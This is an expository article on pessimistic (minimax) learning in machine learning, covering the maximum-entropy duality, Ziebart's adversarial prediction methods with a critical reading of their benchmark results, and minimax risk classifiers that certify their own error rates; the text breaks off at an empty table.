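# Pessimistic learning from examples: what can be proved and where it improves prediction

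## What is a pessimistic learner?

In statistics and machine learning, a pessimistic learner is a method that uses examples to choose a predictor by its worst-case performance. For each candidate predictor, it finds the worst result over all data distributions consistent with the examples, then chooses the predictor whose worst result is least bad. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century statistical decision theory and has since had many names, including minimax learning, robust Bayes, adversarial prediction and distributionally robust optimization. Most machine learning does not work this way.

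### Ordinary training

A learner is given examples, each pairing an input (a photograph, a medical record) with its label (what the photograph shows, whether the patient recovered). A predictor is a rule that turns a new input into a guess at the label, and a loss function measures how bad each guess is. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Log loss applies to predictors that output probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, measured in bits when the base is 2. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of one bit whether or not the event occurs, while a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits if the event occurs and 3.3 bits if it does not.

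The ultimate goal is low expected loss, which is the average loss over the distribution that future pairs will come from. That distribution is unknown and usually can't be estimated in full. In *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, Farnia and Tse (2016) consider predicting a trait from 3,000,000 positions in the genome, each of which can take three values, so there are 3 to the power of 3,000,000 possible inputs.

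The standard workaround is empirical risk minimization (ERM). The learner treats the training sample as if it were the true distribution and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on it. To stop the learner from memorizing the sample, practitioners restrict the choice to a family of predictors, such as linear ones.

ERM works well when future data resemble past data, but otherwise its predictions can be both wrong and highly confident. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, adds up an input's features with learned weights and converts the total to a probability, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and 4 becomes 0.98. An input twice as far out as anything in the training data can therefore get a more confident prediction than any training example did, with no example to support it. *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018), an interview with the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, describes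 a hypothetical image detector that is 80% accurate by day and 40% accurate on a rainy night. Ziebart objects that such a system keeps making strong predictions after its accuracy has dropped.

### The game against an adversary

A firm wants to forecast whether its next delivery will arrive on time, and 70 of its last 100 deliveries did. Under log loss, ERM forecasts 0.7, because the observed frequency gives the lowest average loss on the sample (0.881 bits). If the true probability is 0.6, the average loss of that forecast on new deliveries is 0.6 × 0.515 + 0.4 × 1.737 = 1.004 bits. The firm would have done slightly better by ignoring its records and forecasting 0.5, which has a loss of 1 bit.

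A pessimistic learner begins by stating which probabilities it still regards as possible. Say it allows 0.1 either side of the observed frequency, which gives the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. (With 100 deliveries, an interval built this way contains the truth in roughly 95 samples out of 100, or more.) This collection of surviving distributions is the uncertainty set. The choice of forecast then becomes a game for two players. The learner announces a predictor, and an adversary, who knows the announcement, picks the distribution in the set that makes the expected loss as high as possible. That highest value is the predictor's worst-case risk, and the learner wants the predictor for which it is lowest:

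minimize over predictors q the maximum over distributions P in the set of E_P[loss(Y, q(X))].

In the delivery game, if the forecast is above 0.5, a late delivery produces a larger loss than a punctual one. The adversary therefore makes lateness as common as the set permits, choosing a 0.6 probability of punctual delivery. The best forecast against that choice is also 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.971 bits, while forecasts of 0.5 or below have an expected loss of at least one bit. These choices form a saddle point, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

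Farnia and Tse contrast the minimax approach with ERM, which evaluates predictors on a single distribution, that of the sample, and limits which predictors are allowed. The minimax approach allows every predictor but evaluates each by its worst case over a larger set of distributions.

### From Wald to the entropy theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the underlying rule between 1939 and 1950, which is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. But a learner can learn little if the adversary has no limits. For example, if the delivery probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the rule gives a forecast of 0.5. In the early 1950s Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed versions that restrict the adversary to distributions compatible with partial knowledge.

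A separate tradition in physics arrived at the same idea. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) recount that E. T. Jaynes promoted the principle of maximum entropy from the mid-1950s, which is to use the highest-entropy distribution that fits the available information. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is, and it equals the lowest expected log loss that any forecast can achieve when outcomes are drawn from that distribution. The reason for preferring the most unpredictable distribution remained in dispute.

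Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, gave a reason based on codes. An observer chooses a code for reporting outcomes, nature chooses one of the consistent distributions, and the observer's loss is the average codeword length. Since an efficient code gives an outcome of probability q a codeword of about −log₂ q bits, this is essentially the log-loss game. Topsøe proved that, for any convex set of distributions with bounded entropy, the value of the game is the maximum entropy over the set, and that the observer has exactly one optimal strategy. Any other choice has a worst case higher by at least its divergence from the maximum-entropy distribution. In the delivery example, entropy over the interval is highest at 0.6, the point nearest to a coin flip, where it is 0.971 bits. The divergence of the forecast 0.7 from 0.6 is 0.033 bits, and the two add up to the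 1.004 bits found above.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended the result to other loss functions and gave a short proof for the case that matters most in machine learning, in which the learner knows the averages of certain features. Call the features t(x) and their known averages τ. The uncertainty set holds every distribution that meets this moment constraint. Under mild conditions, one member of the set has the form

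p\*(x) = exp(α₀ + α·t(x)).

A forecaster who predicts p\* has log loss −α₀ − α·t(x) when x occurs. This loss is linear in the features, so its average depends only on the average of t(x), which is τ for every distribution in the set. The expected loss of p\* is therefore −α₀ − α·τ whichever distribution the adversary chooses, and this constant is the entropy of p\*. Any other forecast has at least this expected loss when the adversary chooses p\*, because no forecast beats p\* on outcomes drawn from p\*. So p\* minimizes worst-case log loss. It also maximizes entropy, because the entropy of any other distribution in the set is at most the expected loss of p\* under that distribution, which is the same constant. Under moment constraints, minimizing worst-case log loss and maximizing entropy are therefore the same problem.

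Logistic regression drops out of this once there are inputs as well as labels. Farnia and Tse let the uncertainty set contain every joint distribution in which the inputs occur exactly as in the training data and the average product of each feature with the label also matches. The adversary controls only how labels depend on inputs. Against log loss, the worst such dependence is the one with the highest conditional entropy, and it has precisely the logistic form. Finding its weights is the same calculation as fitting logistic regression by ERM, a duality that Farnia and Tse credit to work by Adam Berger and two colleagues in 1996. So the most ordinary of classifiers was a pessimistic method all along. (Squared error gives ordinary least-squares regression in a similar way.)

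The adversary in this game cannot change the inputs, so the resulting predictor has no protection against changes in them. This is consistent with the earlier complaint about overconfidence on far-out inputs.

Real averages also rarely match sample averages exactly, so a sensible learner allows some slack. Farnia and Tse show that slack in the moment constraints becomes regularization, a penalty on large weights. A practitioner who shrinks weights to avoid overfitting is therefore solving the same game. For the delivery firm, with no inputs beyond a constant, the penalized problem is to minimize ln(1 + eᵃ) − 0.7a + 0.1|a|. The solution has eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ) = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the minimum is 0.971 bits.

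None of this proves that minimax is the right way to make decisions, and Grünwald and Dawid take no side on that question. They warn that minimax approaches have their own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence.

### What separates one method from another

A pessimistic learner's forecast depends on what it treats as unknown. Suppose the firm knows that day deliveries are punctual with probability 0.8 and night deliveries with probability 0.6, and is unsure only how many future orders will be for the night. The interval and the pessimistic forecast are the same as before. But if the firm can see which kind of order it has, it forecasts 0.8 or 0.6, and these forecasts are best whatever the mix of orders. Some methods treat the labels as uncertain, some allow for covariate shift (the mix of inputs changes,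 but the label probabilities for each input do not), and others allow any distribution within a set distance of the training data.

The size of the set matters just as much. If the slack widens from 0.1 to 0.2, the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and the pessimistic forecast falls to 0.5, which the firm could have forecast without its 100 records. With zero slack, pessimism is the same as ERM.

The loss also matters. Under zero-one loss the firm must predict "on time" or "late", and "on time" is the better guess at every probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The pessimist and the ordinary learner therefore both predict "on time", with an error rate somewhere between 20% and 40%. But Grünwald and Dawid show that if nothing is known, the only safe guess under zero-one loss is to toss a fair coin. This can't be worked out from the maximum-entropy distribution alone, because every guess is equally good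 when both outcomes are equally likely.

The last choice is whether to minimize loss or regret. Regret is the expected loss of a forecast minus that of the best forecast for the true distribution. If deliveries are punctual with probability 0.8, the cautious forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.854 bits and the best forecast has 0.722, so the regret is 0.132. The forecast with the lowest worst-case regret is about 0.703. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic variant of Wald's rule, and Grünwald and Dawid think it is the more natural aim in many statistical problems.

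| Forecast | Loss if truth is 0.6 | Loss if truth is 0.8 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.278 |
| 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.132 |
| 0.7 | 1.004 | 0.759 | 1.004 | 0.037 |
| 0.703 | 1.006 | 0.757 | 1.006 | 0.035 |

The ERM forecast of 0.7 has a higher worst loss than a coin-flip forecast of 0.5, but its worst regret is within 0.002 bits of the best possible. The set, the data and the loss function are the same in both comparisons, so anyone who says that pessimism beats ordinary training needs to specify whether they mean worst loss or worst regret.

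### What a guarantee can promise

Claims for pessimistic methods also mix up different kinds of guarantee. One is a bound on future loss. If the true probability lies in the interval, the forecast 0.6 has an average loss of at most 0.971 bits. ERM's training loss of 0.881 bits is not a bound on its future loss. A bound can be true but useless, since always forecasting 0.5 guarantees a loss of exactly one bit.

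Another kind of guarantee is that the learner does no worse than some baseline. The forecast 0.6 has a lower expected loss than the coin flip across the whole interval, but it does not always beat ERM. When the true probability is 0.8, its expected loss is 0.854 bits and ERM's is 0.759. A low worst-case loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner beats a baseline in every case, and the game has to include the comparison with ordinary training if the learner must do no worse than it.

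Optimality in the limit, which statisticians call consistency, means that a method's forecast approaches the truth as the data grow without limit. The pessimistic forecast does this, as ERM's does, if the firm narrows its interval as it collects more records. If the firm always keeps the slack at 0.1, it will still forecast 0.6 after a million records show that 70% of deliveries are on time. A method can have any one of these guarantees without the others.

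### The 2015 grant and its claims

Ziebart, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, made this an explicit research programme with a grant from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. His project summary notes that people say "I don't know" where statistical models give overconfident answers. He proposed starting more pessimistically, by asking how bad the data still to be predicted could be while agreeing with everything observed so far. He planned to analyze the theoretical benefits of this approach and demonstrate its practical ones, mainly for covariate shift and for problems where some mistakes matter more than others.

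According to Ziebart's later slides, *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!*, ERM minimizes an approximate loss on exact training data, while the adversarial method minimizes the exact loss on approximate data. ERM needs the approximation because minimizing zero-one loss directly is computationally intractable even for linear rules, so practitioners use an easier surrogate loss. In theory, the adversarial method is supposed to be consistent and to have bounds on test error that stay below random guessing where ERM's bounds are too loose to be informative, especially under covariate shift.

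According to the slides, pessimistic learning brings practical gains in two areas. The first is specialized losses, such as a table of penalties in which mistaking a dog for a car is five times as bad as mistaking it for a cat, or a rule that counts a box drawn around an object as correct only if it overlaps the true box by 70%. The second is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. An overconfident learner may never choose examples from the regions it has learned least about. Davey also reports an improvement of "over 16%" on the best competing data augmentation method in an object-detection task, but does not give the underlying scores.

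These are a researcher's claims about his own group's methods, and each needs to be tested separately. Ziebart concedes in his slides that the two approaches are sometimes equivalent under log loss, as the entropy theorem implies. His broader claim that pessimism is generally safer or better fails for the delivery firm. Pessimism changes nothing there under zero-one loss, and the cautious forecast's worst-case regret is more than three times that of ERM. Ziebart also left open whether this kind of active learning works when inputs have many features, and whether the games can be solved efficiently when predicting a whole structure instead of a single label.

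## Can assuming the worst produce a better classifier for ordinary data?

Ziebart's group expected pessimistic learning to help even when future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples and there is no shift to guard against. Their reason had more to do with computation than with safety. Assuming an adversary who can change the labels only slightly makes it possible to train on the error rate itself instead of a surrogate.

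### Why ERM uses a substitute loss

A linear classifier predicts the label j with the highest score f_j = θ·φ(x, j), where φ(x, j) is a list of features of the input x and label j together and θ is a list of learned weights. The number of training errors is a step function of the weights, so a small change to a weight usually leaves the number unchanged and gives a search algorithm no information about which direction would reduce it. Finding the weights with the fewest errors is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every large problem.

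The usual surrogates, such as log loss, are convex, or bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the lowest value. The support vector machine (SVM) uses another convex surrogate, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the true label's score minus its rival's. The hinge loss is zero when m is at least 1 and rises in a straight line as m falls below 1.

With three or more labels, the correct label has several rivals, and a surrogate loss has to combine them. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018) compares three well-known ways to do this. The Crammer-Singer loss uses only the strongest rival. The Weston-Watkins loss adds up the hinge losses against all rivals. The loss of Lee, Lin and Wahba (LLW) requires all scores to sum to zero and penalizes each wrong label whose own score is above −1, regardless of the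 gaps between scores. The choice of method determines whether the surrogate leads to the right classifier.

### From a game to a loss function

*Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) sets up a game that keeps the exact loss when a table assigns unequal penalties to different errors. *Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Liu and colleagues, 2016) recasts the zero-one version as empirical risk minimization, and the 2018 paper extended the method to other losses. Farnia and Tse reached a similar duality by generalizing conditional entropy beyond log loss.

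The players choose probabilities for every training input. The predictor guesses label a with probability p(a|x), and the adversary makes b the true label with probability q(b|x). The game is to

minimize over p the maximum over q of (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a Σ_b p(a|x_i) q(b|x_i) loss(a, b),

where the adversary's labels must give the features the same average as the real labels do:

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_b q(b|x_i) φ(x_i, b) = (1/n) Σ_i φ(x_i, y_i).

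Fathony and colleagues turn this into ERM in four steps.

1. Let the adversary move first. The expected loss is linear in p and linear in q, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of moves doesn't affect the value.
2. Replace the constraint with a price. Add θ·(φ(x_i, b) − φ(x_i, y_i)), averaged over the adversary's labels, and minimize over θ. If the adversary breaks the constraint, some θ pushes the total down without limit, so breaking it never pays.
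3. Move the minimization over θ to the outside. A more general minimax theorem, due to Sion, permits this.
4. Split the game up. Once θ is fixed, nothing connects one training input to another, so each example becomes a small game of its own.

The value of the small game for an example with scores f and true label y is

AL(f, y) = max over q of [ min over a of Σ_b q_b loss(a, b) + Σ_b q_b f_b ] − f_y.

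The last step is to choose the θ that minimizes the average of AL over the training set. This is ERM with a new loss, which Fathony and colleagues call the adversarial surrogate loss, and θ now serves as the weights of a linear classifier. For any fixed q, the expression is a straight-line function of the scores. A maximum of straight-line functions is convex, so AL is convex even when the original loss is not.

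The method avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the linear rule with the fewest training errors by solving an easier one. In the easier problem, the predictor can randomize, and the adversary has to match the training labels only in their feature averages.

### The zero-one version

Under zero-one loss, the predictor's best response to q is to guess the most likely label, which gives an error rate of 1 − max_j q_j. The gap between label j's score and the true label's score is ψ_j = f_j − f_y. The adversary chooses q to maximize 1 − max_j q_j + Σ_j q_j ψ_j.

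Suppose the adversary caps every probability at m. It then does best to fill the highest-scoring labels up to the cap, one after another, with any remainder going to the next label. As m varies, the result changes along straight segments that meet where m is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the best cap is at one of those points or at 1. At each of them the adversary spreads its probability evenly over a set S of labels, which gives

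AL(f, y) = max over non-empty S of (Σ_{j in S} ψ_j + |S| − 1) / |S|.

With three classes scored 1.0, 0.6 and 0, where class 1 is the true one, the gaps are 0, −0.4 and −1. The set {1} gives 0, {1, 2} gives (−0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.3, and all three give (−1.4 + 2)/3 = 0.2. No other set gives a larger value, so the loss is 0.3. The predictor's equilibrium strategy is to guess class 1 with probability 0.7 and class 2 with probability 0.3, so its chance of being wrong is also 0.3.

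The Crammer-Singer loss for the same scores is 1 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.6. Halving a loss does not move its minimum, so the adversarial loss's lower value is not an advantage in itself. The two losses respond differently to additional rivals. If class 3's score also rises to 0.6, the Crammer-Singer loss stays at 0.6, while the adversarial loss rises to (−0.8 + 2)/3 = 0.4.

The learner doesn't have to check all 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets of the k labels. It sorts the labels by score and adds them from the highest down until the loss stops rising, which takes on the order of k log k steps.

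### Fisher consistency

A surrogate is Fisher consistent if minimizing it on the true distribution, with no limit on the predictor, yields the best possible decisions. For two labels there is a simple test, which *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) recounts: a convex loss passes exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The hinge loss and the log loss both pass. (The "adversarial" in that paper's title refers to attacks that alter the inputs, a different problem in which no convex loss is consistent.)

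With three labels, the Crammer-Singer loss is not Fisher consistent. Suppose the true label probabilities for some input are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the right decision is label 1. If all scores are equal, the expected loss is 1. Raising label 1's score by a small amount t increases it to 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t. Equal scores are the unique best choice here (up to adding a constant to all of them), so a learner with unlimited data ends up with a three-way tie. The scores tie like this whenever there are at least three possible labels and none has a probability of one half or more. The Weston-Watkins loss isn't Fisher consistent either, which leaves LLW as the only one that is.

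Minimizing the adversarial loss gives the right prediction in this example. Equal scores have an adversarial loss of 2/3 whichever label is true. Scoring label 1 higher than the others by 1 gives a loss of 0 when label 1 is true and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.6, which is also the lowest error rate any classifier can have on this input. No scores can do better, because the adversary can always play the true probabilities, which guarantees an average loss of at least 0.6. Fathony and colleagues prove consistency for any loss table in which a right answer always has a lower loss than a wrong one, provided there is a single best label. When several labels tie for best, their general result guarantees only that some minimizers of the surrogate are right, not that all are.

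In the NIPS reviews of *Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2016), one referee called its loss the first consistent one built on gaps between scores. Another doubted that the proof was a significant contribution, since the new loss becomes the same as LLW in the ideal limit. The theoretical problem it addressed was also narrow, because it affected SVMs but not logistic regression. Log loss is already consistent for any number of labels, since the true probabilities minimize it.

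The condition "no limit on the predictor" is also a problem, because real learners choose from a limited family, such as linear rules or networks of a certain size. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that ordinary consistency is not relevant to such learners, citing 2013 experiments by Long and Servedio in which some inconsistent losses did significantly better than a consistent one. The losses that did better were consistent for the particular family of predictors used.

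Zhong replaces the all-or-nothing property with inequalities that limit how far a predictor's error can be from the best in its family, given how far its surrogate loss is from the best. For smooth two-label losses, the relation is a square root near zero, so a surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its best guarantees an error rate only within about 0.01 of its best. That result does not cover the adversarial zero-one loss, which has corners. With two labels and an unrestricted predictor, a short calculation shows that the excess error is at most twice the excess adversarial loss, which is a better, linear rate. But the plain hinge loss also has a linear rate, so this is not a reason to choose the adversarial loss over it.

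### Tests on small datasets

In their 2018 paper, Fathony and colleagues report three sets of experiments, each with 20 random splits into training and test data. On every dataset, they tested whether each method was significantly worse than the best one at the 5% level. The splits reuse the same examples, so they aren't independent and the test probably finds too many differences. They ran the methods with the original features and again with a Gaussian kernel, a standard way to give a linear method a very rich set of features.

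| Task and measure | Features | Adversarial average | Best baseline average | Adversarial best or tied | That baseline best or tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one, accuracy | Original | 81.59% | 81.25% (Crammer-Singer) | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Zero-one, accuracy | Kernel | 85.14% | 85.00% (Crammer-Singer) | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Ordinal, mean absolute error | Original | 0.613 | 0.618 (reduction to two-label problems) | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
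| Ordinal, mean absolute error | Kernel | 0.531 | 0.566 (SVOREX) | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Abstention loss | Original | 0.186 | 0.207 (Crammer-Singer) | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Abstention loss | Kernel | 0.175 | 0.200 (Crammer-Singer) | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

"Tied" here means not significantly worse than the best method.

For zero-one loss, the adversarial method had at most a slight edge over Crammer-Singer and Weston-Watkins. The datasets came from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark problems, and had 3 to 15 classes and 74 to 4,435 training examples. The adversarial method led Crammer-Singer by about a third of a percentage point with the original features and by half that with the kernel. It was significantly worse than the best method on three datasets in each setting, compared with five for Weston-Watkins and four or five for Crammer-Singer.

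LLW, the older consistent loss, averaged only 68.80% accuracy with the original features and was significantly worse than the best method on all 12 datasets. Fathony and colleagues say they mostly picked datasets with few features, partly to show this weakness. With the kernel, LLW averages 84.93%, and its accuracy on a dataset of hand movements rises from 34.0% to 83.2%. So the new loss clearly beats LLW only when features are scarce, which is also when Fisher consistency means least. A NIPS referee had criticized the 2016 experiments on the same grounds.

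The ordinal experiments use labels with a natural order, such as poor, fair and good, and the loss is the distance between the guess and the truth. Here the adversary's best strategy puts half its probability on each of two labels (or all of it on one), and the loss becomes

max over i and j of (f_i + f_j + j − i)/2 − f_y.

Fathony and colleagues tested two versions of the adversarial method, one with a single set of weights plus thresholds between the labels and one with separate weights for each label. The threshold version generally did better on small datasets and the separate-weights version on large ones. Both versions performed about as well as their closest competitors. The threshold version had an average error of 0.626, compared with 0.629 for a hinge method that penalizes every violated threshold.

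The kernel results look much stronger, since the adversarial method significantly beats both baselines on four of eight datasets. But more than half of its average lead over each baseline comes from one dataset, on computer processors. On that dataset, SVOREX, a hinge method that penalizes only the thresholds next to the true label, has an error of 0.628 with the kernel and 0.467 without it. A richer set of features shouldn't hurt a well-tuned method that much, so part of the lead may come from badly fitted baselines.

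The abstention results have a similar problem, because the adversarial classifier that can abstain has a higher average loss than the one that never does. Abstaining incurs a loss of one half, and the adversarial rule is to abstain whenever the top score leads the second by less than one half. This rule has the lowest average loss in the abstention experiments, at 0.186 with the original features and 0.175 with the kernel. But a classifier that never abstains can be scored on this task too, since its abstention loss is its error rate. On the same 12 datasets, the ordinary adversarial classifier from the zero-one experiments has average error rates of 0.184 with the original features and 0.149 with the kernel.

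The baselines lost even more by abstaining. On a dataset of satellite images, Crammer-Singer with the original features has an error rate of 0.153 when it always answers and an abstention loss of 0.337 when it can abstain. That dataset accounts for about three quarters of the adversarial method's average lead over Crammer-Singer. Fathony and colleagues left the baselines' abstention thresholds at their default values, which may explain these losses. In any case, beating these baselines is weak evidence that pessimism helps a classifier decide when to abstain.

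### The 16% gain in object detection

The largest claimed gain, the "over 16%" that Davey quotes, is in finding objects in images. Sima Behpour and Ziebart had first applied the game to object localization, which means drawing a box around an object of known type. The "over 16%" figure comes from the abstract of *ADA* (Behpour, Kitani and Ziebart, 2017).

The label in this problem is a box, and people disagree about where its edges belong. A common remedy is data augmentation, which adds shifted or resized copies of the human-drawn box to the training data. Behpour and colleagues instead let an adversary choose among candidate boxes proposed by a separate program. The adversary assigns probabilities to these candidates to make the predictor's expected loss as large as possible, but the image features inside its boxes must match, on average, those inside the human-drawn boxes. Each box has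 4,096 features, computed by a pre-trained network called VGG16. The loss depends on the overlap between the predicted box and the adversary's box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

A game over every pair of candidate boxes would be slow to solve. The algorithm therefore starts with a few boxes, solves that small game, adds each player's best reply, and repeats until neither player can improve. The final solution is also an equilibrium of the full game.

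The main tests used ten types of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The baselines were a hinge-loss SVM for structured outputs and a form of logistic regression. The scores below are average precision, from 0 to 100, and the SVM scored at least as high as logistic regression in every row.

| Test | Overlap required | Best baseline | Adversarial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
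| Localization, baseline without augmentation | 50% | 77.7 | 94.2 | 16.5 |
| Localization, baseline without augmentation | 70% | 47.8 | 62.3 | 14.5 |
| Localization, baseline with its best augmentation | 50% | 83.8 | 94.2 | 10.4 |
| Localization, baseline with its best augmentation | 70% | 55.7 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Detection, baseline with augmentation | 70% | 39.3 | 55.1 | 15.8 |

Detection is harder than localization because the classifier also has to name the object. None of these results exactly matches the description of an improvement of "over 16%" on the best augmentation method in a detection task. The detection experiment comes closest, with a gap of 15.8 points. The localization gap is 16.5 points, but the baselines in that test used no augmentation. *ADA* (Behpour, Kitani and Ziebart, 2019), the published version, reports a gain of "about 16%" on ImageNet in its abstract, which agrees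 with the detection result, and gains of about 5% on Pascal VOC and 2% on MS-COCO, two other standard detection benchmarks.

The gain is real on the ImageNet test, but it's much smaller elsewhere and varies a lot with the network that supplies the features. On the 20 object types of the 2007 Pascal VOC benchmark, the adversarial method scored 67.9 against the SVM's 66.1 with VGG16, and was worse on six types. With the newer ResNet101, the scores were 71.3 and 66.5. With AlexNet, the oldest of the three, they were 68.0 and 58.6, which would make the adversarial method slightly better with AlexNet than with VGG16. Some of the AlexNet result comes from an odd score of 69.5 for potted plants, where the adversarial method scored only 30.2 with VGG16 and 36.6 with ResNet101.

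In all of these experiments, deep networks supply fixed features, and only the linear layer on top is trained with the adversarial loss. The results show that the loss can help a linear layer, but not what would happen if it were used to train the whole network. The method also makes two changes at once, training on the overlap measure and treating the human-drawn boxes as uncertain, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

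### The adversary cannot touch the inputs

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that pessimism makes these classifiers generalize better. Fathony and colleagues prove that the predictor's expected loss is at most the value of the game, as long as the true label probabilities satisfy the moment constraints. But the expectation is over the training inputs, so the bound covers fresh labels for the same photographs or patients, not the new ones a classifier is used on.

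The theorem can guarantee little about new inputs, as an extreme case shows. If the features include a separate marker for every pair of training input and label, matching the feature averages forces the adversary to give every training input its observed label. The predictor memorizes the labels and the value of the game is zero, but new inputs have no markers. The theorem still holds, though its condition now requires the true labels to be deterministic.

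The two theoretical advantages place conflicting demands on the feature set, because Fisher consistency requires one rich enough to represent any classifier, while the upper limit on loss requires one small enough that the true label probabilities plausibly match the sample averages. Allowing slack in the constraints eases this conflict, and Farnia and Tse use the resulting regularization to bound the worst-case loss on new data. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) gives performance guarantees for a broader class of minimax classifiers.

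After the four-step derivation, the methods tested here are ERM methods with an unusual convex loss. How well they generalize from training inputs to new ones therefore depends on the number of examples, the richness of the features and the penalty on large weights, as it does for any other ERM method. Any gain on ordinary data has to come from the shape of the loss, and on the small benchmarks the other losses did nearly as well.

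## Can a learner certify its own error rate while it trains?

The adversary in the last section could change the labels but not the inputs, so the value of the game bounded the error only on inputs already in the training set. *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez, 2020) lets the adversary change the inputs as well. Training one of the paper's minimax risk classifiers (MRCs) also produces an upper limit on its error rate for new inputs, without a test set. In this section, "the certificate" means this limit.

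### Letting the inputs vary

An MRC starts from a list of features Φ(x, y) of an input and label together. The learner computes the average of each feature over the n training examples, τ, and chooses a width λ for each one. The uncertainty set is

U = all distributions p over inputs and labels with |E_p[Φ(x, y)] − τ| ≤ λ for every feature.

Earlier methods required inputs to have exactly their training-set frequencies. The true distribution almost never meets this condition, because a finite sample leaves out most possible inputs. Without the condition, the true distribution belongs to U whenever its feature averages lie within λ of the sample averages. Standard confidence intervals give a λ large enough for this to happen with any chosen probability, such as 95%.

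The learner then minimizes the highest error rate over U. If the true distribution is in U, the value minimized in training is an upper bound on the error rate for new examples, however complicated the classifier is.

Suppose there are no inputs, two possible labels and 185 examples, 70% of which have label 1. The only feature equals 1 when the label is 1 and 0 otherwise, so τ is 0.7. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to be from its expectation, gives a 95% interval of plus or minus √(ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 185)), or about 0.1. U is therefore the interval from 0.6 to 0.8, the same as the delivery firm's. Randomizing doesn't help, since predicting 1 with a probability h above one half has a worst-case error of 0.6 − 0.2h, which is lowest when h is 1. The MRC therefore always predicts 1, with a certified error between 0.2 and 0.4.

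### The optimization problem

Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, give the general problem. The learner looks for one weight per feature, μ, to

minimize 1 − τ·μ + φ(μ) + λ·|μ|,

where φ(μ) is the maximum, over all inputs x and non-empty sets of labels C, of (Σ_{y in C} Φ(x, y)·μ − 1)/|C|. The minimum value is the certificate. The penalty on large weights, λ·|μ|, is heaviest for features whose averages are least certain.

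This is nearly the same as minimizing the adversarial surrogate loss, except that the surrogate averages φ over the training inputs, while an MRC takes the maximum of φ over all inputs. A maximum is at least as large as an average, so covering unseen inputs raises the certificate. In the small case, the expression to minimize is 0.5 − 0.1μ when μ is between 0 and 1, and 0.4μ when μ is above 1. The minimum is 0.4, at μ = 1.

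For a new input, the classifier gives each label a probability proportional to Φ(x, y)·μ − φ(μ), counting negative values as zero. If no label has a positive value, it picks one uniformly at random. People usually prefer the deterministic version, which always picks the label with the highest score. Its error is at most twice that of the randomized version and often lower, but the certificate above covers only the randomized version. Solving a separate convex problem gives an upper bound on the deterministic version's error.

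The matching lower bound comes from finding the distribution in U that is kindest to the trained classifier h:

maximize over μ: 1 − τ·μ + min over x and y of (Φ(x, y)·μ − h(y|x)) − λ·|μ|.

For the classifier that always predicts 1, this gives 0.2. If the truth lies in U, the error can't be below that.

### What the theorems guarantee

A certificate can still be informative when the true distribution lies outside the set. Writing τ∞ for the true feature averages, Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald prove that

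true error ≤ certificate + (|τ∞ − τ| − λ)·|μ|.

If a feature's sample average is off by more than the allowed width, the bound grows by the excess times the feature's weight. In the small case, if the true probability of label 1 were 0.55, the sample average would be off by 0.15, which exceeds the width of 0.1 by 0.05. The bound would become 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, which equals the true error.

A second theorem compares the classifier with an ideal one built from the true feature averages. If the widths cover the errors in τ, the classifier's true error is at most the ideal certificate plus 2λ·|μ∞|, where μ∞ are the ideal weights. Valid widths shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the added term takes four times as many examples. The ideal certificate may still be high, because even exact averages help little if the features have little to do with the label.

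The third result is universal consistency, meaning that the error approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve, whatever the true distribution. It requires bounded random features from a characteristic kernel, meaning that any two different distributions differ in the average of at least one feature in the family. The number of features must grow without limit, but no faster than some power of n. The widths must shrink to zero more slowly than √(log n / n), so that U narrows around the true distribution while still containing it. Most of the experiments below use widths proportional to 1/√n, which shrink slightly too fast to meet this condition.

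### How tight the certificates were

In 2020 Mazuelas and colleagues compared an MRC with seven other classifiers on six UCI datasets. They estimated errors by ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the other nine. They computed the bounds once from all the data.

| Dataset | Lower bound | MRC error | Upper bound | SVM error | Random forest error | Adversarial classifier error |
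|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
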